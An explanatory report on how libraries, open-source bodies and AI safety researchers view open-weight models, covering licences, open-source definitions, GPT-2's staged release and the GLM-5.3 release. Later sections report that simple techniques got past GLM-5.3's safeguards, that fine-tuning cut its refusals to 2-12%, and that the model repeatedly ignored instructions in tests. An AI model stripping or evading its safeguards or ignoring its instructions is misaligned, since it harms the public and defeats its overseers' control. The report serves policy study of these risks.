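# Open-culture groups, libraries and AI safety researchers on open models and access to knowledge

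## Who are the two communities, and what do they mean by openness?

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine how it behaves. Anyone may download, run and change such a model. Libraries and open-culture groups (organisations that work for open source software, open licensing, open access to research, digital rights and free knowledge) hold that information and tools should be free to use, study and share. AI safety researchers study how advanced AI could cause severe harm, through misuse or loss of human control, and how to prevent it. Many of them hold that some models are too dangerous to publish, because nobody can take a published model back. The two communities also have views about the books and web pages that developers train models on and about who owns what the models produce, but these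 views divide along quite different lines.

A release in the summer of 2026 drew both reactions. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu AI, warned that its new language model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, so it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai then posted all 320 billion weights under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with them.

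*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. It concludes that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers can do, but adds that defenders can use the model too. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, replied on 6 October that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in more than a month (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The lack of public reports is weak evidence in either direction, because attackers rarely disclose their tools.

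Librarians were looking at open weights in the same fortnight for a different reason, patron privacy. On 25 August, *Open-Weight AI Models for Local and Private Use* (2026), from the Ontario Council of University Libraries (OCUL), recommended models that run on a workstation or laptop as a better fit with library ethics than ChatGPT or Claude. When a patron asks a hosted chatbot about a diagnosis or a debt, the question goes to the company that runs it, while a model on the library's own computer can answer without sending the question to anyone. *AI for Academic Libraries* (Downes, 2026) quotes Kari Weaver, who wrote the full article, naming Ministral-3 14B, Qwen3 14B and Olmo-3 as good enough for many everyday library tasks.

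GLM-5.3 was not on Weaver's list, and its size made it an unlikely candidate. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others fit on a personal device. At two bytes per weight, a model with 14 billion weights takes up 28 gigabytes, and compressed versions run on a good laptop. GLM-5.3 takes up about 640 gigabytes. Librarians and safety researchers are therefore often thinking of different models when they discuss open publication, so it matters a good deal whether a rule written for large models would also cover small ones.

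### Weights, training data and outputs

A language model takes in a passage of text and calculates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. It does this mostly by multiplying the input by large tables of numbers called weights. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the model real text, compares each prediction with the fragment that actually followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of fragments, the developer has a finished file of weights. The file does not contain the training text in readable form, although models can sometimes reproduce passages word for word.

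With closed access, the developer keeps that file on its own servers, and people use the model through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send requests and receive answers. MIT Technology Review, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), reports that Anthropic screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, but that neither is possible with a copy of an open model on someone else's machine. The owner of a copy can also fine-tune it, or train it a little further on new examples, and researchers have found it surprisingly easy to make a safe open model comply with harmful requests that way. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) also starts from the fact that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

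People who argue about "open AI" may be arguing about what a model may be trained on, who may have a copy of it, or who owns its output.

What a developer may use to train a model is mainly a copyright question, because training requires copying the works. Some works are in the public domain, so no copyright protects them and anyone may use them. In the United States, these include books published before 1931 and most writing by federal employees. For other works, a developer needs either permission or an exception in the law. Many of the relevant exceptions concern text and data mining, the computer analysis of large bodies of text or data. Scholars did this long before chatbots, for instance to trace a word's meaning through a century of newspapers. Lawyers disagree to some extent about whether the term also covers AI training.

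American law instead has a general exception called fair use, which permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works. Courts decide each case by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the work; how much of the work was used; and the effect on the market for the original. No single factor is decisive, so outcomes are hard to predict. The Association of Research Libraries finds this flexibility useful. In principles issued in April 2024 and reproduced by Price (2024) in *ARL Publishes "Research Libraries Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence (AI)"*, it asserts that copyright law in the United States and Canada can already handle many of the questions that AI raises.

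The dispute over who may hold the model is the one about weights, and it is largely independent of copyright. A developer could train only on public domain books and still keep the weights secret. Plenty of developers do the reverse, and publish weights without saying much about the data behind them. Qwen3 came out that way, while the Allen Institute for AI released Olmo-3 together with its training data and code. (How much of this a developer must share before a model counts as open source is itself contested; the Open Source Initiative published a definition in October 2024.)

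Model outputs, such as paragraphs or pictures, also raise the legal question of whether anybody holds copyright in them or whether they belong to the public domain from the start. Developers want to control outputs for a commercial reason, since a competitor can train a new model on a stronger model's answers. Several companies forbid this technique, called distillation, in their terms of service.

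### Where the access commitments come from

The library tradition is the oldest. The American Library Association adopted its Library Bill of Rights in 1939, committing itself to resist censorship and provide material on all sides of a question. Librarians call this intellectual freedom. It requires privacy, because readers who think someone is keeping a list will avoid certain books. The association's Code of Ethics states, "We protect each library user's right to privacy and confidentiality", and the wording covers what patrons seek as well as what they borrow.

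A working group applied these values to AI in the American Library Association's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* (2026). The association advises libraries to find out, before buying a product, whether the vendor logs prompts, how long it keeps them and whether it trains on them. It says libraries must not have to give up control of their data to get AI features, and it wants them to advocate for open-source, community-governed tools where possible. It presents openness as a way to inspect tools and control them locally, and warns against treating openness as proof that a tool is better for the environment.

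The free software movement defined more exactly what sharing a tool involves. Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced a free operating system in 1983 and founded the Free Software Foundation two years later. The foundation calls a program free if its users have four freedoms: to run it for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. Studying and changing a program requires its source code, the form in which programmers write it. The conflict with AI safety starts with the freedom to run a program for any purpose, which leaves the author no say over how others use it. The Open Source Initiative, founded in 1998, promoted the same idea to businesses under a less political name, "open source".

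Scholars took up a similar cause for research. In February 2002 the signatories of the Budapest Open Access Initiative called for journal articles to be free online for anyone to read, copy, distribute, search, crawl and pass as data to software. The last of these is fairly close to what an AI training pipeline does, though the signatories did not have chatbots in mind. They wanted copyright only to let authors control the integrity of their work and receive proper credit.

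Creative Commons made this sort of permission easy to give. The law professor Lawrence Lessig and others founded it in 2001, and it published its first licences in December 2002. An author picks a standard licence that lets everyone copy the work on stated conditions, such as giving credit or not making money from it. Wikipedia, much of the open access literature and hundreds of millions of photographs now carry such licences. Millions of authors gave permission years before any company wanted their work as training data.

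A licence only helps when the owner is willing to grant it. The access-to-knowledge movement tried to change the law itself. In 2004 Argentina and Brazil asked the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency where states negotiate copyright and patent treaties, to put development ahead of ever stronger protection. Campaigners, scholars and library groups backed them in the Geneva Declaration on the Future of WIPO. The member states adopted a Development Agenda of 45 recommendations in 2007. In 2013 they concluded the Marrakesh Treaty, which lets libraries and charities make accessible copies of books for blind readers and send them across borders. Most of the campaign concerned people in poorer countries who could not afford textbooks or medicines. Advocates of open models now raise the same worry, that a few rich companies will own what everybody needs.

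For most of this history, the party that stood to lose from openness was a publisher or a software company, but encryption was an exception. The US government of the 1990s treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it or, in practice, to post it online. The Electronic Frontier Foundation supported the mathematician Daniel Bernstein when he sued for the right to publish his code, and in 1996 a federal judge held that source code is speech under the First Amendment. Digital rights lawyers remember being right when they fought the claim that some code is too dangerous to publish, long before the debate over language models.

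These ten bodies come up most often in the debate:

| Body | Since | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| American Library Association (ALA) | 1876 | Represents US libraries and library workers; writes their code of ethics |
| Association of Research Libraries (ARL) | 1932 | Represents large research libraries in the US and Canada, notably on copyright |
| International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA) | 1927 | Speaks for libraries worldwide, including at WIPO |
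| Creative Commons | 2001 | Writes and maintains free public licences for creative works |
| Open Source Initiative (OSI) | 1998 | Maintains the Open Source Definition and approves software licences |
| Wikimedia Foundation | 2003 | Hosts Wikipedia and its sister projects |
| Internet Archive | 1996 | Preserves web pages and lends digitised books |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) | 1990 | Litigates and campaigns for civil liberties online |
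| Mozilla | 1998 | Develops the Firefox browser; funds and advocates open technology |
| EleutherAI | 2020 | Trains and studies open language models and publishes datasets |

The library associations came to AI through their own work, as librarians decided how to use it and what to demand of vendors. *A New Paradigm for Librarianship* (Garcia-Febo, 2025) lists the associations' milestones from 2019 to 2025, including IFLA's statement on AI in October 2020, ARL's principles in April 2024 and a set of competencies for academic library workers in October 2025. Nearly everything on the list is training, surveys, conferences or ethical guidance. For several years, a small circle of safety researchers, rather than librarians, dealt with the release of dangerous models.

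### From OpenAI's promise to GPT-2

Openness had supporters in that circle at first. OpenAI introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company that wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Elon Musk, one of the two co-chairs, told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could have all the power. That argument would support releasing every model, though the founders did not explicitly promise to do so.

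Others doubted this within months. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, an analysis for the Future of Life Institute, reported disagreement both inside and outside the AI safety community and called the fear of concentrated power justified. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the fullest treatment in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), which appeared first as a technical report and then in the journal *Global Policy* in 2017.

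Bostrom writes that a laboratory can be open to different degrees about its source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expects more openness to do good in the short run, mainly because useful software spreads faster when it is free. He worries about the period just before someone builds AI more capable than people.

His argument depends on how close the race is. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front. Suppose a developer has a working system but needs six more months to build and test ways to control it. It can take that time if it has a comfortable lead, but in a tight race it would lose the lead to someone less careful, and a larger field is more likely to include such a developer. The same applies to any safety measure that slows a system down. If the safe version runs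 a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer far ahead of its rivals can choose the safe version.

Bostrom grants Musk's point that openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits, but weighs it against the danger of having many independent actors. If some future technology makes attack much easier than defence, every additional actor who has it adds to the risk of disaster. He doubts that many AI systems would keep one another in check, partly because open development encourages everybody to build on the same code, so the systems might all share the same flaw. Openness about safety work and goals looks good to him on almost any assumptions, but the case for openness about code and science depends on trade-offs that he leaves unresolved.

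Bostrom's list of things to be open about leaves out weights. He assumed that a rival with the published algorithms would still have to find the computing power and the data. A rival who downloads the weights gets a model already trained with both. To that extent, open weights make the race closer than anything he considered would, although a downloader still needs hardware to run the model and much more to train a better one.

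The first real test came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. The company published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It then released larger versions in stages, and Solaiman et al. (2019) explain in *Release strategies and the social impacts of language models* that this staged release left time between versions to analyse risks and benefits. The version with 124 million weights came out in February, the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the full 1.56 billion version in November. Meanwhile, four universities and institutes studied the full model under agreement, an early case of what people now call structured access.

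Many machine learning researchers were annoyed that OpenAI withheld GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, records academic language researchers complaining in the first days that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract attention. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University adds a more serious objection, that other scientists could not easily replicate or verify the work without the model. CSET found that people in AI policy mostly approved of the decision. They did not think GPT-2 especially dangerous either, but they liked the idea of practising on a model that wasn't dangerous.

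OpenAI gathered some information while it held back the weights. In August it reported a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. Automatic detectors reached an accuracy in the low to mid 90s, in percent, and OpenAI thought a usable one would need at least 99.9%. Arithmetic supports a high threshold, since a detector that wrongly flags 5% of genuine posts would flag 50,000 in every million. OpenAI had also heard from more than five groups that had replicated the model, so withholding the weights had provided only a few months' delay. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the remaining weights.

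Each side could find support in this episode. The predicted flood of machine-written propaganda had not come by the time of the full release, and the largest GPT-2 has about a ninth as many weights as the models that Weaver now recommends for a librarian's laptop. But several groups had voluntarily followed OpenAI's example. Researchers at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington kept back the large versions of a similar model, and Hugging Face declined to release the large GPT-2 with its own demonstration. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI thought both the stages and the partnerships worth repeating. Z.ai's delay for GLM-5.3 has the same form, but it is two weeks instead of nine months, and the model can write working exploits.

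Connor Leahy, an independent researcher who replicated GPT-2, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after discussing it with the company and other researchers. In 2020 he helped found EleutherAI, whose volunteers trained open models because OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor only through an API. He later started an AI safety company, Conjecture, and became a prominent campaigner for strict limits on advanced AI.

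### Divisions within each community

Leahy's career is unusual, but the communities overlap in less dramatic ways, and neither has a single position. Information Today's *A Comparative Analysis of Public Library Generative AI Policies* (2026) covers 16 public library systems. Most aim at "responsible innovation", but their tolerance for risk varies widely. The American Library Association describes a considered decision not to use an AI product as an affirmative professional choice. A panel at its 2026 conference, covered by American Libraries' *Exercising Agency with AI* (2026), advised both librarians who adopt the technology and those who do not. A library that refuses all generative AI has little use for open weights, even if it values openness. The Open Source Initiative takes no view on whether governments should regulate AI. Its policy manager, Katie Steen-James, explains in the organisation's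 *Open Source Software, Public Policy, and the Stakes of Getting It Right* that it wants legislators to understand two points. Limits on downstream use do not fit open source licences, and any liability should fall on those who deploy a system, not on the volunteers who wrote the code.

Safety researchers disagree about which models are dangerous enough to withhold, and about whether open models might make the world safer. Hedlin wants the United States to develop safer open-weight models as a national priority, because Chinese ones will otherwise set the standard. The company Thinking Machines Lab published two open-weight models in 2026. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls safe open models public goods because they spread AI development widely, but also warns that "release is irreversible". It recommends choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each step.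 Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they help prevent a mass concentration of power. Musk made the same argument in 2015, and an access-to-knowledge campaigner would recognise it too.

Companies on both sides have money at stake. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on, wants more American open models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, is more cautious, and critics have accused his company of wanting to ban open models to protect its business. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

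## When is an AI model open source, and may its licence forbid harmful uses?

The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3, one of the models that Weaver recommends to librarians, under a licence that the Open Source Initiative has approved for software. But Qwen3 does not meet the Initiative's October 2024 definition of open source AI, because Alibaba has kept the training code and data private. BLOOM, a multilingual model released in 2022 by the large volunteer project BigScience, came with much fuller documentation. It does not meet the definition either, because its licence forbids thirteen kinds of use.

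### What a developer has to publish

An open source program has to come with its source code, in the form a programmer would choose for making changes. Models have no obvious equivalent, since nobody can sensibly edit weights by hand. The Open Source Initiative therefore asked volunteers what a person needs to change a trained model, and based its definition of open source AI on their answers.

The Open Source Initiative bases its definition of open source AI on the four freedoms of free software, including the freedom to use a system "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission". Under this definition, a developer must publish the model's weights on terms that let everyone use, study, modify and share them. The developer must also publish the complete code for training and running the model, including the code used to clean and filter the data. For the data itself, the developer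 has to provide only "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

To provide data information, the developer must describe all the training data, including where it came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. The developer must also list every dataset that is public or for sale and explain how to get it. A company that trained on hospital records has to describe them but doesn't have to release them. The definition sets no test for how close an "equivalent" system must be to the original, and even the original developer would rarely get the same weights by retraining.

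The Initiative gives its reasons in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to common questions. These answers go slightly further than the definition itself by saying that developers must share any training data they can legally pass on. The definition only tells them to list it.

Volunteers tested existing models against the definition. EleutherAI's Pythia, an early OLMo from the Allen Institute, Google's T5 and two models from the LLM360 project passed. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok failed. BLOOM would probably have passed with a different licence. The Initiative calls these trial results and does not certify models. None of the models that passed was near the frontier in 2024. Most of the weights that worry safety researchers do not meet the Initiative's definition, although newspapers and politicians often call them open source.

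### The argument over training data

Mozilla and EleutherAI both endorsed the definition, according to Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* (2024). The Free Software Foundation wants more than the definition requires. Zoë Kooyman, who runs the foundation, argued in slides for a 2025 developers' conference that training data should be free, so that users can retrain a model from scratch as well as train it further. FOSS Force quotes the foundation's view that a machine learning application is free only if all its training data is free too.

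Suppose a coding model keeps suggesting an insecure way to store passwords. Anyone with the weights can train it further on better examples, and that often works. But only someone with the training data can look for the texts that caused the problem, check whether an attacker planted them, or retrain the model without them. The developers of Debian, a volunteer-maintained version of Linux, considered a stricter rule than the Initiative's in 2025. According to the Debian papers, some models that satisfy the Initiative might fail Debian's rule.

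The Initiative's main reply is that a duty to publish training data could force developers to break the law. According to an article for All Things Open, European exceptions for text and data mining let developers train on copyrighted works but not distribute copies. Privacy rules protect medical records, and some communities restrict the sharing of Indigenous knowledge. Even old books can be a problem, because a work can be in the public domain in one country and under copyright in another. The Initiative expects that a rule requiring all the data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche.

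It also denies that training data is the equivalent of source code. A programmer can reliably rebuild Linux from its source, but repeating a training run may not produce the same model. The volunteers who advised the Initiative thought the code for training and data processing mattered more than the data to someone changing a model.

The legal reply is strong for medical records and copyrighted books. It does not justify withholding data that a company could publish but would rather not, and the definition's text does not clearly require the company to publish it. The reply about modification is fair, since most people adapt a model by fine-tuning it. But the four freedoms also include the freedom to study, and on that point the foundation has the better case, because people cannot use a description of a dataset to answer questions its author did not think of.

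Retraining a model also costs far more than rebuilding a program, so most people couldn't afford to use their right to do it. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Machine-Learning-Assisted Programming that Respects User Freedom* (2024), however, argues that hardware is now powerful enough to rebuild language models repeatedly.

The two organisations disagree more about terminology than about practice. The Free Software Foundation has accepted that a developer may have good moral reasons to withhold medical data, and that using the resulting model may be excusable, but it would still call the model nonfree. The Open Source Initiative has kept working on the problem. In 2025 it published a paper on data governance with the think tank Open Future, and in its *2025 Annual Report* it promises further work on the definition in 2026.

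### Licences that ban harmful uses

The freedom to use a model for any purpose conflicts more directly with safety. Under an open source licence, an author who opposes the arms trade must still let arms makers run the program.

BigScience (2022), by contrast, released BLOOM under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the model free of charge if they avoid thirteen banned uses. For example, they may not use the model to exploit minors, harass people or spread provable falsehoods to hurt someone, and they may not publish its text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. Some bans cover whole fields, such as medical advice and predicting who will commit a crime.

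The bans work through copyright, because BigScience gives permission to copy the model only to people who respect the list of banned uses. Anyone who passes BLOOM on must include the same bans in their own terms as an enforceable clause. This duty also applies to modified versions, and even to a new model trained on BLOOM's outputs to perform similarly.

The RAIL Initiative, which writes Responsible AI Licenses, soon turned BLOOM's terms into a general licence for models, and the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion also adapted them. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral* (2025) lists Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and many DeepSeek models as having similar clauses. It also reports that PEReN, a French government centre for digital regulation, prefers very open models whose licences forbid unethical use.

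Supporters of use restrictions do not always call their licences open source. BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* states that its licence for code-writing models is not an open source licence. The Free Software Foundation thinks such licences are wrong whatever they are called. In April 2026 its licensing manager called them nonfree and unethical, in a post that Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes at length. He argued that they give users neither the source code nor the training inputs, so the developer keeps its power over users while looking responsible. He also argued that they stop people from using programs for the common good.

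BLOOM's medical ban shows what he means. A charity that wanted to explain test results to patients in a language that commercial chatbots handle badly could not use BLOOM, however careful its doctors were. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* tells people in that position to write to the licensor and ask for an exception. That is a reasonable offer, but open source licences exist so that people don't have to ask for permission. Singhal (2024), of the Free Software Foundation Europe, concludes that checks on ethics belong in regulation, not in licences.

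### Who could enforce a ban?

Suppose somebody downloads BLOOM anonymously and uses it to write a thousand abusive messages. To enforce its licence, BigScience would first have to learn that BLOOM wrote them, and text carries no reliable mark of its origin. It would then need a court to make the messaging service identify the sender. Finally, somebody would have to pay for a lawsuit, and the licensor is "the participants of BigScience", a loose group of researchers from many institutions.

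Someone harmed by a use that the licence forbids may be unable to enforce it. In *Open RAIL M Unclear*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) imagines that another company improves BigScience's model and a user of the improved version harasses him. He asks whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, and whether BigScience could sue the company for doing nothing. Contract law sometimes lets outsiders enforce a promise that the parties meant to benefit them. Mitchell leaves open whether the licence's ban on harmful uses is such a promise.

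The RAIL Initiative, which wrote the licence, leaves enforcement to each licensor's discretion and hopes that the possibility of enforcement will deter misuse. It points out that BLOOM's terms let the licensor restrict misuse remotely. However, BigScience has no remote access to copies on other people's computers. *'Ethical Source'*, a chapter in The Turing Way, a handbook for researchers, notes that there is no case law on enforcing such terms.

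A deeper problem is that copyright may not cover weights. American copyright protects original expression by a human author. People design the training process but do not choose the resulting numbers. The Open Source Initiative takes no position on whether copyright covers weights and expects the law to become clearer. Because of this uncertainty, it asks for approved "terms" for weights rather than "licences".

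If copyright does cover weights, the owner can sue a stranger who copies them outside the licence, even one who never agreed to anything. If it does not, the bans are only a contract, and a contract binds the people who made it. Somebody who clicked to accept the terms has probably made one. Somebody who got the file from a friend probably has not. BigScience tries to cover this gap by requiring each distributor to bind the next person, but the chain ends at the first distributor who ignores the rule. (Open source developers have the same difficulty. The Initiative permits a condition that modified models must stay open, and without copyright that condition would be no easier to enforce than BLOOM's list.)

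So the bans mostly restrain people who read licences, such as a medical software company that sees the clause and chooses another model. A criminal will use the model anyway. BLOOM's list doesn't mention weapons or hacking, the dangers that safety researchers talk about most, and covers them only through a general ban on illegal use. Someone willing to risk prison for building a biological weapon has little reason to fear a claim for breach of licence. Use bans require the open source movement to give up one of its principles in return for very little protection against catastrophic misuse.

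### False openness and the G7's four labels

Companies have commercial reasons to write their own licences too. Meta promoted its Llama models as open source while its terms required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a separate licence. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, *Wisconsin Law Review*, 2026) treats Llama as the leading case of "openwashing", or taking credit for openness that a developer has not delivered. It cites a survey of 40 text generators whose makers called them open. For roughly the bottom third, the makers shared the weights and little or nothing else. The article suggests that regulators might treat such claims as a deceptive trade practice.

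Gabriel Toscano, working with the Open Source Initiative, looked at about 20,000 models on the hosting site Hugging Face whose names or descriptions contained the word "open". In his preliminary results from 2025, 58% had no known licence listed, and about 28% used Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard open source licences. Large companies tended to put standard licences on small or old models and custom terms on their flagships. Some exceptions matter for safety, such as GLM-5.3, which has an MIT licence.

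On 29 May 2026, the digital ministers of the G7 group of rich democracies approved the *G7 Vision on AI Openness*, a non-binding paper that sorts models into four tiers. "Open Source AI with Open Data" includes the weights, all the code and the full training data. "Open Source AI" allows gaps in the data where sharing is legally or technically impossible. "Open Weights AI" needs only the weights and the code to run them, under an open source licence. A model whose licence restricts its use, for commercial or ethical reasons, is classed as "Weights Available AI".

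The Open Source Initiative helped to draft the paper over three months. The Open Source Initiative (2026) acknowledges that the paper is stricter than the initiative's own definition, because describing data is no longer enough to justify withholding it. This moves partway towards the Free Software Foundation's position, and the top tier provides a label for models that meet nearly all of the foundation's demands.

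Three models show how the labels work. Nobel and colleagues compiled most of the details for Qwen3 and Llama 4, and Toscano quotes the clause about the European Union.

| | Olmo-3 (Allen Institute) | Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Llama 4 (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public, Apache 2.0 | Public, Apache 2.0 | Public, Meta's own licence |
| Code to run it | Public | Public | Public |
| Training code | Public | Private | Private |
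| Training data | Public | Private | Private |
| Limits on use | None in the licence | None in the licence | List of banned uses; separate licence for the largest companies; no rights in multimodal models for people or companies based in the EU |
| Open source by the 2024 definition? | Very probably | No | No |
| Likely G7 label | Open Source AI with Open Data | Open Weights AI | Weights Available AI |

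A librarian may find that a model credits a local history to the wrong author. If the model is Olmo-3, she can search its training texts for the mistake. If it is Qwen3, she can train it further on corrected examples, but she can't find out where it learned the error. The same is true of Llama 4, except that she must follow Meta's policy, and Meta doesn't license the model to people who live in the European Union.

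Even Olmo-3 does not fully fit its label. The Allen Institute can license its collection of texts, but it cannot grant everyone the freedom to reuse the web pages in it, because it does not own their copyrights.

BLOOM belongs in the lowest tier with Llama 4 because both licences restrict use, even though BigScience documented its model well enough to come close to the Initiative's definition. A single ranking cannot distinguish a developer that hides its methods from one that publishes them but forbids harassment.

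The G7 ministers also say little that helps safety researchers. They mention dual-use concerns but call for future work on the risks of AI "that is not fully open", with malicious use as an example. A thief or a terrorist needs the weights and a way to run them, and all four tiers supply both. Publishing the training data as well helps people study a model but doesn't make it harder to misuse.

### Why the name matters in law

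Nobel and colleagues would replace the single scale of openness with eight components of an AI system: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions that a company gives a model), operational controls and records, applications, and the people who do the work. Each can be more or less open, and each affects the others. For example, freely available weights are of limited use to someone who cannot get the chips to run them. Nobel and colleagues value openness only for what it achieves, so they disagree with people who regard it as a right.

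Their method is useful because the risks and benefits come from different parts. Published safety tests let outsiders check a developer's work, while published weights end the developer's control over misuse. American liability law may reward the wrong choice, they argue. A developer who posts weights "as is" and gives up control can deny responsibility for what strangers do, whereas one who publishes its logs and safety evaluations hands evidence to anybody who wants to sue for negligence. They call for rules that protect the second kind of openness and discourage reckless use of the first, but they offer a research agenda and no draft law. (Their appendix also lists openly licensed training data as a requirement of the Initiative's definition, which the definition's text does not impose.)

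Legislators have mostly used the single term "open source". The EU's AI Act relieves developers of some duties when they publish models under free and open-source licences. Nobel and colleagues complain that the Act defines those licences vaguely and does not require developers to release their training data in return. The definition of "open source" therefore affects who gets the relief, and in 2025 the Open Source Initiative lobbied members of the European Parliament against openwashing. A test based on the licence alone could deny the relief to BLOOM, because its licence bans harassment, and grant it to a far more capable model under the MIT licence. The Act limits that problem by withdrawing the relief from models that pose systemic risk.

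## Why do safety researchers want to limit the release of some models?

A licence does little to stop a determined criminal. Safety researchers who worry about catastrophic misuse therefore concentrate on an earlier decision, whether to publish the weights at all. Their argument against publishing has four premises:

1. Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights.
2. People who have the weights can remove the model's safeguards, such as its training to refuse harmful requests.
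3. The developer cannot monitor what people do with their copies.
4. Some capabilities would let people who misuse them cause mass harm.

The researchers conclude that if all of this is true of a model, its developer should not publish the weights. The argument does not apply to models without dangerous capabilities, so it is not a reason to withhold the small models that Weaver recommends to librarians. Critics have mostly attacked the argument for leaving out the benefits of release and the harm that would happen even without it.

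### What a developer gives up

Even companies that publish weights accept that release is irreversible. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. They work for Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, and for Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Flaws in an open model are also harder to fix, because a correction reaches only the people who choose to install it, whereas a company that hosts a closed model can correct it for every user at once.

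Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced attackers to account for most of the added risk from frontier open models, because the largest models need expensive hardware. Vonk (2026) usually argues for running models locally, but in *Open weights, no brakes* he is less reassured by this barrier, noting that for GLM-5.3 it is only the cost of renting the hardware.

The evidence that users can remove safeguards is also strong. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested how well GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, resisted prompts meant to get harmful answers. CAISI cautioned that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. According to Vonk, Anthropic's researchers modified GLM-5.3 and found that it then refused only 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, with no loss of accuracy on science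 questions. Modified copies were online within days of the release.

Some researchers are trying to build models that resist tampering. MIT Technology Review, as summarised in *Media Monitor*, reports that a recent preprint found no current method that withstands every attack. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's refusals, so a hospital or a school could also weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

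Z.ai cannot watch for misuse on other people's computers or trace an attack back to a user, and people can remove any hidden marks that would identify a picture or text as machine-made. Many people use open models through hosting companies, which can keep logs and turn customers away. But an attacker can avoid those companies by running a model locally, where the privacy that librarians value also protects criminals.

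### Which models could cause mass harm?

Models differ in whether their capabilities could cause mass harm, so developers have to check each release separately. Biology and hacking get the most attention.

In August 2025, as OpenAI prepared to publish an open model called gpt-oss-120b, its researchers tested it on practical laboratory knowledge that could matter for biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's frontier closed models. Leading Chinese open models scored about the same. The best models, open or closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities, but OpenAI still published it. A good score on written questions is not enough to produce a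 working weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practice.

Many safety researchers worry as much about AI that escapes human control as about misuse, but loss of control is a weaker reason to keep weights closed. A model that deceives its users could do so from its developer's own servers. Tse and colleagues leave this risk off their list because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. Open models have shown some early signs of trouble. The security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), but this finding does not show that publishing the weights made the problem worse.

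For hacking there is much more evidence, because testers can build a vulnerable computer network and see whether a model breaks into it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The further open models lag behind closed ones, the more time defenders have to prepare for what the open ones will be able to do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of this gap in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, each with earlier closed models that performed about equally well.

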